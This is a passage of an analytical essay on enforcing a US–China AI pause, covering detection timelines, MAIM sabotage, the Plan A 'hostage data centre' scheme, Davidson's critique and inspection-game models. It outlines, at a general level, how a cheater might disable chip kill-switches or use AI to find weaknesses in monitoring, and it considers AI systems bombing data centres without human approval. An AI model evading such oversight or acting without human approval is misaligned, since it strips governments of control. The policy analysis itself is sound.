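A cheating state would also need time to turn the model into power. If cyberattacks were enough, this might take days, and the fastest case would take about two months in total. New weapons would probably add months, even if the state's engineers worked ten times as fast as usual. An industrial lead would take years. The evidence thus allows anything from about two months to several years, and it would be wrong to treat either end as the expected case.

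A system that takes six months from violation to completed response, like the one in the earlier example, could handle payoff times longer than six months. That includes most cases in which the cheater needs new weapons or factories, provided that governments can still undo the gain once the model exists. The system would fail if the cheater needed only a finished model and could have it in three months. (The formal models of detection discussed below explicitly include this shrinking window.) Agreeing on the response beforehand could cut the time for deciding and acting from three months to perhaps one. That would leave two months for detection in the middle row of the right-hand column, but still less than one in the bottom row.

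To catch the fastest projects in time, inspectors would have to treat an earlier step as the violation. A state must obtain 45,000 chips, move them and connect them before its AI researchers can begin. If that takes six months, a project that succeeds two months after the research starts takes eight months in all, and inspectors who treat missing chips as the violation have five months to find them. The IAEA made a similar change when it began to count finding a hidden workshop as detection, even if no plutonium had left the plant. This approach would not help against a state that had hidden its chips before the treaty was signed, so the first count of chips would matter more than any later inspection.

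## Plan A and MAIM: threatening to destroy a cheater's computing

A hidden project that takes three months can succeed even if inspectors notice it on the first day, because governments may need that long to decide and act. MAIM and Plan A would both cut this delay to days or hours by preparing, long before any violation, to destroy the cheater's computing. MAIM requires no treaty, while Plan A is a treaty that also settles where each side builds its data centres.

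### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the treaty-free version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the stand-off in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

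A state that tries to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and may then be able to dictate to its rivals. Both outcomes are bad for its rivals, so they would rather disable the project than wait. A government that understands this should expect sabotage before its project is nearly complete, and therefore has little reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position and only have to recognise it.

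They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic actions. A rival would begin by spying on developers' messages and devices. It could then secretly spoil training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities.

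The owner of a data centre could do little to protect it. Nothing can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to try to protect their data centres, just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both sides vulnerable.

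In the earlier formula, sabotage raises the penalty L, since a cheater loses its training run and perhaps its chips. It also shortens the time to decide, because no council has to approve the response. The threat may help inspectors too, since a state that fears an attack on its data centres has a reason to let outsiders confirm that the centres are only serving customers.

### What would provoke an attack

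A government can sabotage only what it knows about, and progress in AI is hard to observe from outside. Satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing, and METR struggled to measure progress even with Anthropic's cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging app. They also suggest, in an idea they call speculative, that AI inspectors might later read a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was complying.

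These replies are most convincing for the kind of project they assume, a government programme in a desert compound that satellites can easily see. A few tens of thousands of chips in an ordinary industrial building would be much harder to target, and their owner would guard its phones more carefully.

Another objection to MAIM is that its red line is unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the threshold depends on the rival's judgement. If a state thinks it may suffer sabotage even when it holds back, it gains little by holding back. The MIRI draft instead sets a numerical limit, so a government can tell whether it is breaking the rule.

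Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the escalation ladder common knowledge and using inspections to separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services. A state would then know what its rival might do, but less about which projects would provoke a response. They list defining the thresholds for a response among the "wicked" problems of AI policy, which have no clear criteria for success.

Sabotage could also escalate into war, since a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. To lower that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles and to build data centres far from cities. They also want to keep chips away from rogue regimes, since MAIM assumes participants are rational.

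*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, points to an advantage of covert attacks. Training runs are unpredictable, so a failure caused by sabotage can look like an accident. But this also weakens deterrence, because a government that blames a failed run on bad luck doesn't learn that its rival is willing to attack. A government may also mistake a real accident for sabotage and retaliate. The saboteur might not know whether the attack worked. Covert sabotage can therefore delay a project without discouraging the next one. An open attack makes the threat clear, but at a much higher risk of war.

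Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the stand-off to last for decades. They think states that want the benefits of more capable AI will adopt verification to reduce the danger of sabotage.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, starts from verification and adds the threat of destroying a cheater's computing to enforce it. It is a year-by-year scenario by forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They call their strategy Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

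Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not a listed author, describes its verification system in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and searches for large data centres. They would then move all the chips to declared, licensed sites called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could check what the other was computing. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

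The two governments would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause with AI systems about as capable as the most talented humans, and use a very large number of those systems to work out how to build more powerful ones safely.

Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow. It holds back algorithms instead, because they spread more easily than chips. Plentiful computing would also let developers accept what the project calls a "safety tax", the loss of efficiency from choosing a method that is easier to check. For example, they could keep using models that reason in readable text, even if models that reason in their own internal numbers would be more efficient.

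Companies would have to publish their training code and algorithms, though they could keep their trained models and some data secret. Since competitors could quickly copy any new method, companies would have less to gain from looking for one. Outside experts could check safety claims, and each country could have its own regulator instead of relying on a secretive global one.

Publishing everything would also help anyone running a covert project. One of the scenario's authors has made rough estimates of the trade-off, which assume that algorithms and computing each account for half of AI progress:

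| Policy | Share of progress that covert projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| Publish almost all code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected auditors work in isolation and release redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolate auditors almost completely | 7% | 0% |

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post argued for restricting research and its publication, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could secretly use it. The first agreed that this would be very bad news but said that restrictions would at least delay the discovery.

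### Data centres as hostages

The AI Futures Project calls its enforcement system "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. To keep running, the chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China discovered that the United States had broken the agreement, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

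One author explains why each side's data centres should be close to the other's territory. If they were farther away, the two sides might fight over them, the owner might defend them successfully, or nobody might bother to destroy them. If the United States had its data centres in Mongolia, it could not hold off China, but it could destroy its own equipment as it left so that China could not take it. In the best case, no bombs would fall. Each side would then fall back on a smaller "cold storage" of chips, divided to reflect the balance before the deal.

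Much of Plan A addresses weaknesses in MAIM. Each side knows which buildings are at risk and has agreed what counts as a violation. With auditors and monitoring equipment inside the data centres, a forbidden run might be detected within hours, and the messages could be stopped without missiles.

But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that easy targets might make a crisis more dangerous. A country whose nuclear submarines would survive an attack can wait for better information, but a country whose data centres could be destroyed at any time would be under pressure to use them before it lost them. Its rival could be tempted to seize them, and a false alarm might lead to their rapid destruction. Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both governments would have to agree.

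### How much a covert project could hide

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI, working from outside, could link only 78% of frontier chips to known owners. Governments should do much better because they could demand sales records and send inspectors, but to reach 98.5% they would have to account for most of the other 22%.

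The project has also estimated how many chips a competent Chinese effort could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began a year before the agreement. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing, and the median was about 1.5 million H100e at the time of the launch. The estimate does not account for the chance that inspectors find the effort later. The team thinks an American effort could probably hide a similar amount, but has studied that case less closely.

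The scenario assumes a smaller covert project, with about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide. About half of the 200 million would be doing AI research, so the covert project would have about 0.5% of the world's research computing.

Alexander reports that even the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. The project's rule of thumb, that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, allows a rough check. If a leading company with 20 million H100e could complete an explosion in one year, a hidden project with 500,000 H100e, a fortieth as much, would take about 13 years. One with 1.5 million would take about six. Whether a cheater would need a decade therefore depends heavily on how many chips the inspectors fail to find.

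It also depends on how large a dangerous training run has to be. The run in earlier examples took 10²⁷ FLOP, which 500,000 H100s could finish in 58 days. But by 2029 in the scenario, the 100 million H100e doing AI research could perform 10²⁷ operations in about seven hours. If superintelligence needed so little computation, somebody would probably have built it before the agreement began. Negotiators of a treaty signed that late can therefore assume that the dangerous run is much larger, as long as algorithms improve only slowly afterwards. A covert team would undermine that assumption if it found a much better method or had stolen an advanced model.

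Plan A says inspectors would very probably find a hidden project with 500,000 chips. It expresses confidence that no such project exists by 2040 in its scenario, thanks to better lie detectors and AI inspectors that can check a site without revealing its secrets. Neither technology is ready, so this confidence depends on predicting how the tools will develop as well as whether anyone will cheat.

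One author estimates a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the participants, or gets close enough to force them to act, within ten years. He puts the chance that the agreement itself breaks down or weakens significantly in that time at about 50%. Past agreements partly support his pessimism. Alexander notes that the START treaties lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let the last one expire in 2026, while the Iran deal lasted barely two years.

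He also estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well, compared with 50% for a simple cap on computing and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% is for a plan that works as intended, so it doesn't include the 50% risk of breakdown.

### Dry tinder

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that if the agreement breaks down, the chips it allowed states to build could make the situation worse than if they had never signed. He compares the chips to wooden structures that a city builds to study a fire it has stopped outside the gates. If the fire gets in, the structures help it spread.

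His calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own numbers. The deal pauses software progress in about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion, but the world's stock of chips continues to grow about fivefold a year. After three years, there is about 100 times as much computing. Growth then slows, but by 2040 computing has increased about another 100 times, to about 10,000 times the original amount.

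Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase therefore makes it 25 times as fast in 2033, and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it about 600 (5⁴) times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Most of the uncertainty is in the factor of five. Research that is waiting for an experiment to finish gains nothing from additional chips, and nobody has tested whether the factor would hold over four successive tenfold increases. With a lower factor, the explosion would still speed up:

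| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in computing | Breakdown in 2033 | Breakdown in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Threefold | 6 weeks | 4½ days |
| Twofold | 3 months | 3 weeks |

Governments that need three months to decide and act would be too late in nearly every case, even if they detected the violation immediately. If the factor is two, a breakdown in 2033 would leave them just enough time to respond and no time to detect the violation.

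Software progress would also make a fast intelligence explosion easier to start. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and the international body that runs the agreement decides which are too dangerous to use. Even the forbidden methods would therefore be public, and a cheater could adopt them all at once. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough chips for a dangerously fast explosion, so the participants would have to watch more potential cheaters. Each participant might be tempted to move first for fear that another was about to.

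The timing matters because a breakdown is more likely after a few years than immediately. If the 50% risk over ten years came from the same chance of failure every year, an agreement that began in 2030 would have about a 19% chance of failing by 2033 and a 31% chance of failing between 2033 and 2040. About three in five breakdowns would therefore happen after the stock of chips had grown at least a hundredfold.

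Davidson says that how much this matters depends on the danger without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it 100 times as fast would add little to the danger. But if the risk of extinction was 10% without Plan A, and a shortage of computing would have prevented a software explosion, Plan A could cause a fast explosion and greatly increase the risk.

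### Acting within days

Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to contain this danger, but Davidson doubts that it would be quick or reliable enough. If auditors took several days to notice a violation, the intelligence explosion could already be over. A cheater could also copy its improved models and algorithms elsewhere just before the attack, and keep its lead when both sides started to rebuild. It might have millions of AI systems as capable as human experts looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests that all AI systems in every country should have built-in safeguards against doing this.

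Destroying the data centres quickly may be just as hard. A cheater could secretly disable the mechanism that shuts down its chips when "continue" messages stop arriving. Even if the mechanism worked, the messages would have to be frequent. In the 14-hour case, chips that needed a new message only once a day might keep running through the whole explosion. The cheater could also fly in troops to defend its data centres, so Davidson would keep the owner's armed forces out of the host country and its surroundings.

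A third power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, it might have to place some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then depend on China to destroy some of Europe's computing, and China and Europe might cheat together.

Davidson is most concerned that a government able to destroy the data centres would choose not to. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. China might likewise refrain from destroying American data centres because it would lose its own, but Plan A works only if China is willing to attack.

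Suppose the United States cheats in 2040. Davidson cites the project's projection that the United States would then have 35% of the world's declared computing and China 20%. If both sides destroyed their declared data centres, only the chips in cold storage would remain, with 80% held by the United States and 8% by China. China would go from having more than half as much computing as the United States to having a tenth. The United States would also keep any better models it had already copied, so punishing it would leave China further behind. The smaller stock of chips would slow the race for everyone, but only a government that feared the technology itself would accept falling further behind in exchange.

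Carrying out the threat would cause enormous economic damage. To stop the cheater from soon replacing its data centres, its rival would also have to destroy its chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them. Plan A confines AI-driven industry to zones where each side can destroy the other's, and by 2040 this industry would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that the chip-maker Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. Companies would fight much harder to prevent the destruction of most of the economy.

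The would-be cheater's estimate of this reluctance affects deterrence. Let success be worth 10,000 and the loss of its data centres and factories cost 5,000. The chance of timely destruction must then exceed 67%. If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting the violation in time, but the cheater believes its rival has only a 60% chance of acting, the combined chance is 57%. It will cheat, even though the monitoring works almost perfectly. (Gan tests Plan A in one of the game models discussed below.)

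Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation, as a possible fix. This would remove the hesitation, but every false alarm would be a disaster. A system with a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm each day would have a 97% chance of destroying somebody's data centres by mistake within ten years. To get that below 4%, the daily chance would have to be about one in 100,000. The IAEA can accept a false alarm rate of nearly 5%, because inspectors who find an apparent shortfall of plutonium begin by asking questions.

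### More chips or better software

The authors accept that the problem is real, and one of them writes that growth in computing could easily lead to more risk than no slowdown at all if governments did not prepare to destroy the computing. He defends the growth because a covert project can copy published algorithms but not the billions of additional chips in guarded data centres, so a hidden stock matters less as the participants add chips. If a covert project with 500,000 H100e did not grow while the world's total increased a hundredfold, its share would fall from 0.25% to 0.0025%.

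Large arsenals gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same kind of margin, since a few hidden missiles changed little. But the chips that make a covert project insignificant also make an open breakdown faster, so a treaty designer has to decide which is the greater danger. The author estimates a 50% chance of a breakdown and a 20% chance of a successful covert project. He expects a covert project to lead to slightly worse outcomes, but not by enough to outweigh its lower probability.

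Davidson would reverse the plan by banning new chip factories and any growth in computing, while slowly improving the software. A breakdown of the agreement would then be less explosive, because neither side would have thousands of times more chips than when it signed. Countries also wouldn't need to threaten each other's economies.

He acknowledges that this has serious drawbacks. With a fixed amount of computing, developers would have to move sooner from large models that reason in readable text to smaller, less transparent ones. He thinks they will eventually have to learn to make such models safe anyway, and could use early, easily monitored AI to help.

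Covert projects could also obtain software advances more easily than chips. Davidson proposes tighter security and algorithms that work well only with a very large number of chips. Developers could also design software around the particular chips in declared data centres, so that it ran very inefficiently elsewhere. If these measures failed, a hidden project would benefit from every improvement while its share of the world's computing stayed at 0.25%, and its forbidden run would become shorter every year.

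Some of the project's collaborators already prefer limits on chips. In the discussion of the launch post, a member of Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, said that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years by themselves, even if research into algorithms continued. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of research ideas that Larsen, a co-author of the scenario, published the day after the launch, mentions Davidson's objection and proposes a version of the scenario that mainly limits computing. Larsen expects this version to be easier to enforce.

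Governments could go further and dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. Any hidden chips would then be more valuable, because 100,000 chips give little advantage over rivals with billions but might give a large one over rivals with none.

Davidson's other main worry is the balance of power. Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in computing, and publishing algorithms would remove the American lead in software. He thinks China's industrial strength might then let it win a race if the agreement broke down. Alexander thinks the same feature might persuade Beijing to sign, since an enforced tie would suit the country that is behind. Preserving the American lead would make the plan easier to defend in Washington but less acceptable to Beijing.

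Davidson is unsure whether growth in hardware or in software is safer, and thinks the AI Futures Project is unsure too. He would start with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If the participants found that they could not trust the new models, they could add more chips, although building them would take time. If they started with hardware and then found that they could not detect violations and destroy data centres quickly enough, they would have to persuade owners to give up chips and factories that had become very valuable.

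## Two game models of how much detection is enough

The growing stock of chips that worries Davidson about Plan A would also speed up a secret violation, leaving the other side less time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a game model to work out how fast that time would run out. The model draws on decades of mathematical work on inspectors and the people they inspect.

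### Inspection games

An inspection game models an inspector who cannot check everything and someone who might gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to studies of arms control in the 1960s.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, begins with a complaint from Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors brought in only half of what they cost. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, dodging the fare stops paying once inspectors check one passenger in twenty, which is the fare divided by the fine. But a transport company that cares only about money would have no reason to check tickets if everyone paid. It would cut inspections until dodging became worthwhile again, so in equilibrium a few passengers always cheat.

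Treaty inspectors have a similar problem, because checks on a state that always complies can only produce false alarms. Avenhaus shows that inspectors can avoid this problem by publicly and credibly committing to an inspection scheme before the state decides what to do. If the scheme is strict enough, complying is the state's best choice.

Timing matters when a cheater gains more the longer it goes unnoticed. In one of the models, a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds a violation, and inspectors also make one interim visit. If the interim visit is just as reliable, it should come after six months. A state then has six months before it is caught, whether it cheats on the first day or waits for the inspectors to leave. If the visit misses half of all violations, it should come after four months. A state that starts on the first day has either four months or twelve, an average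 of eight, and one that starts just after the visit also has eight. Less reliable inspectors should therefore come earlier, and the penalty has to be larger because the cheater has more time.

*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) also treats inspection as a sequence of moves. The usual test in this literature, stated in *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), is whether a state expects to gain less from cheating than from complying. Gan applies that test to an AI pause.

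### A pause as a game

The game has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, and either can secretly resume capabilities work.

Gan scores each outcome by multiplying the value of what a country would have without a catastrophe by the chance of avoiding one, then subtracting costs. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both develop AI, each can expect half of the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither develops AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

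| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country advances secretly and gets no answer | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while the other advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. Advancing gives it a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they held back.

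With monitoring, proof of a secret project turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If the other country has a response window of w months, the chance that a finding arrives in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

For example, if findings come once every ten months on average (m = 0.1) and the window is 12 months, the chance of a timely finding is 70%. After a timely finding, the injured country resumes its own development, and both countries end up in the race.

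Let p be the chance of a timely finding. A cheater expects 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p, and would get 2.5 by complying. The two are equal when p is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. To reach 32% within 12 months, m has to be about 0.032. At that rate a finding takes 31 months on average, far longer than the 12 months the cheater needs, but the cheater still expects to be no better off than if it had complied.

The response in this game is the restoration that Iklé considered too weak. It works because racing is so much worse for both sides than pausing. In the earlier formula, G is 0.7 and L, the loss of the agreement, is 1.5. The injured country would also carry out the threat, since its payoff is 1.0 if it races and 0.6 if it waits.

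### Deterring an attempt and surviving one

At the 32% threshold, a government that tried to break out would still succeed 68% of the time, so Gan gives a separate formula for limiting that chance. To keep it at or below a tolerated level b, the monitoring rate m has to be at least ln(1/b)/w. If b is 10% and the window w is 12 months, m has to be about 0.19, six times the rate required for deterrence.

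Governments would probably not pay for that much monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 × m. The deterrent rate costs 0.86, which leaves the pause worth 1.64 to each side. The higher rate would cost 5.2, more than twice what the pause is worth before monitoring. The most either country would pay is its whole gain from the agreement, 1.5, which would buy about 0.056 findings a month. Even at that rate, a breakout begun on the first day would succeed 51% of the time.

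The first standard is enough if every government reasons as the model assumes. The second is needed if a government might misjudge the odds, or want control more than its rival realised. If there is a one in ten chance that such a government attempts a breakout during the pause, the chance of a successful breakout is 6.8% at the deterrence threshold and 1% at the IAEA's 90% detection goal. MIRI's draft treaty leaves no room for even one breakout, so it would have to meet the second standard.

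### The clock

The follower is six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leading country. As it catches up, there is less left to copy, so the last stretch depends on its own research. In a simplified version of the model, if copying starts out about four times as fast as the follower's own research, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

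The follower's own research gets faster as its chips accumulate. Gan assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months and that four times the computing makes research twice as fast, so research speed doubles every year. A secret project launched in month 24 of the pause starts from the same AI models as one launched on the first day, but does its own research four times as fast.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Average wait for a finding (months) | Worth of the agreement after monitoring |
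|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than keep paying for inspectors. Deterrence requires m × w to reach 0.383, and the countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, so the break-even window is 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither government would think it worth the money.

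The visible gap between the two countries stays the same all this time, so a treaty that fixed its detection standard at the start could fail without anyone noticing. Gan's example is a rule requiring inspectors to find violations within a year, which suits a 12-month window. But a project that began in month 12 could catch up in 8.61 months. If inspectors found it after ten months, they would have met the standard but been too late.

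If nobody added chips, a project launched in month 24 would take as long as one launched on the first day. This is a point in favour of Davidson's hardware freeze, though the model does not cover the software progress he would allow.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
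| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower gets 41% of its early progress by copying | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing as the leader | never starts |

Each month a government takes to respond shortens the agreement by about four months. If deciding and acting took three months, as in the earlier examples, the agreement would hold only until about month 7.

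Cheaper monitoring helps more than any other change in the table. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If it costs twice as much, deterrence would need a window of nearly 14 months, but the window is never longer than 12. Whether there is an agreement could therefore depend on the verification research that Baker and colleagues describe.

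Matched safety research means that the follower commits to doing as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. This makes the pause safer, so complying is worth more and cheating is less tempting, though it does not slow a cheater. In the simulations, it lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% risk raises the payoff for complying from 2.5 to 2.6, and the countries can then manage with a window of 5.44 months. The agreement would still last longer than before even if the extra inspections made monitoring up to 27% more expensive.

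The more evenly matched two rivals are, the less time there is to detect cheating. A follower with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even if it started six months behind, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, such an agreement could at least begin. If the two countries are level when the pause starts, a cheater is ahead from the first day, so Gan has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months' worth of progress, the agreement holds until month 12.4, but if it is six months' worth, the agreement never starts. Plan A would push the United States and China towards being level.

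Governments could also lengthen the window directly. If better security at leading laboratories halved the rate at which ideas leaked, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Halving the growth of its research capacity, perhaps through export controls on chips, would add only 1.3 months.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so it is worth varying them. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the payoffs become 4.3 for pausing, 6.4 for a successful breakout and 2.2 for racing. The required chance of detection rises from 32% to 50%, and the agreement ends around month 11. However much a government values control, the required chance never goes above 70%. In the earlier formula it approached 100%, because the gain from cheating grew while the penalty stayed fixed. Here the penalty grows too, because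 a race would put the larger prize at greater risk. This is a reason for optimism, but only if catching the cheater restores an even race, which it would not do if the cheater had already copied a better model.

The threat to restart the race is believable only if the injured country would rather race than wait. With the assumed payoffs, racing is worse than waiting once it carries more than a 53% chance of catastrophe. The injured country would then prefer to let the cheater win, and a cheater who knew this would have nothing to fear from inspectors. Davidson has the same worry about governments that would have to destroy data centres.

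The model's scenario is that dangerous. In it, a race that starts when the pause would have begun ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, while a 36-month pause carries a risk of only 2.3%. With these risks, no amount of monitoring deters cheating until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to race to be believable. The agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous, so that a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start. But the pause is then worth less, and at the baseline cost of monitoring the agreement ends almost at once.

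Most of the physical numbers are judgements rather than measurements, and come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. They include an 18-month run from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a 75% chance of catastrophe during that run at full speed, and the 12-month catch-up time. The 81% share for copying is the value at which the model reproduces a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers a partial check. It puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American laboratories. This is consistent with China depending heavily on the United States, but does not confirm the exact share. The takeoff speed matters little. If the run took 36 months instead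 of 18, the agreement would end in month 19.1.

The assumption I would least like to rely on is harder to fix by changing a number.

 

The game gives a follower that overtakes the paused leader the full breakout payoff, as if it had won. Gan concedes that this victory does not follow from the rest of the model. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But it then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. After restarting on schedule, the leader still reaches the end point first, in month 39.6.

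If only arriving first matters, this follower's cheating would not be decisive, and the 18.9 months would be too pessimistic. The window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. It could be, because the follower would be ahead for about two years, which is enough time for cyberattacks and perhaps for new weapons. How much the follower could do would depend on the size of its lead, which might be small with such slow research. This reasoning does not apply to a leader that cheats, because the leader would be ahead throughout.

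The simulated benefits of a pause also depend on the assumption that the first project to finish ends the danger for everyone, for instance by stopping the other project. On that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the second country still finishes its project, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

The game leaves out some real difficulties. Findings are always true and public, so false alarms never restart the race. The price of monitoring covers resources but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Daley considers the main obstacle. Even when an agreement can hold, racing is also a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

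### When AGI seems near

Gan's game covers one round of decisions. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (October 2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model two states that face the decision repeatedly until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

The model has two stages. Each state first chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. The states then interact repeatedly, and in each period a state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

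The first stage matters because a government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove anything to a rival. RAND therefore recommends treating chip registries, licences, audits and incident reports as part of national security. Whether restraint is possible depends on the state with more to lose from transparency, so it may be in a government's interest to help its rival build an oversight system. Restraint can also fail even when both states would prefer it, because if each doubts that the other will open up, neither has much reason to go first.

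In the second stage, a state that cheats risks losing the benefits of restraint in every later period. That penalty shrinks as AGI approaches, because fewer periods remain. As an invented example, suppose cheating brings a one-off advantage worth 4, each quarter of restraint is worth 1 more than a quarter of racing, and restraint ends for good if others catch the cheater. With ten years to go, a caught cheater loses 40, so a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The required chance rises to 50% with two years to go and 100% with one year. With nine months left, a caught cheater loses only 3, so a state would cheat even if it were sure to be caught.

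How states act depends on when they believe AGI will arrive, even if they are wrong. Successful restraint pushes the expected date back, which gives punishment more time to take effect. A rumour of a secret foreign project brings the expected date closer and leaves punishment less time, whether or not the project exists.

A state that expects to suffer from a disaster it causes has some reason to comply, so less detection is needed to deter it. Under Gan's payoffs, a lone secret advance raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, and the chance of detection needed is 32%. If the advance added no risk, cheating would be worth 3.7 and the chance of detection needed would be 44%. A government that thought cheating would raise the risk above 34% would rather comply even with no inspectors.

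That caution does not stop what RAND calls positional defection, where a state cheats purely to reach AGI first. A government that trusts its own engineers may see little extra danger in its own project and a great deal in finishing second. Only detection deters this kind of cheating. Another RAND game model, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), reaches a bleaker baseline result. Its two players, the United States and China, would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other, although a shared risk of catastrophe could make cooperation possible.

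### Two ways to run out of time

In both models, an agreement weakens over time. In Gan's model, this happens because chips accumulate during a pause, so a freeze on chips would stop it. In RAND's model, it happens because states expect AGI soon, so a freeze on chips would help only if it changed that expectation. A leaked training method could suddenly make AGI look close again, even with no new chips.

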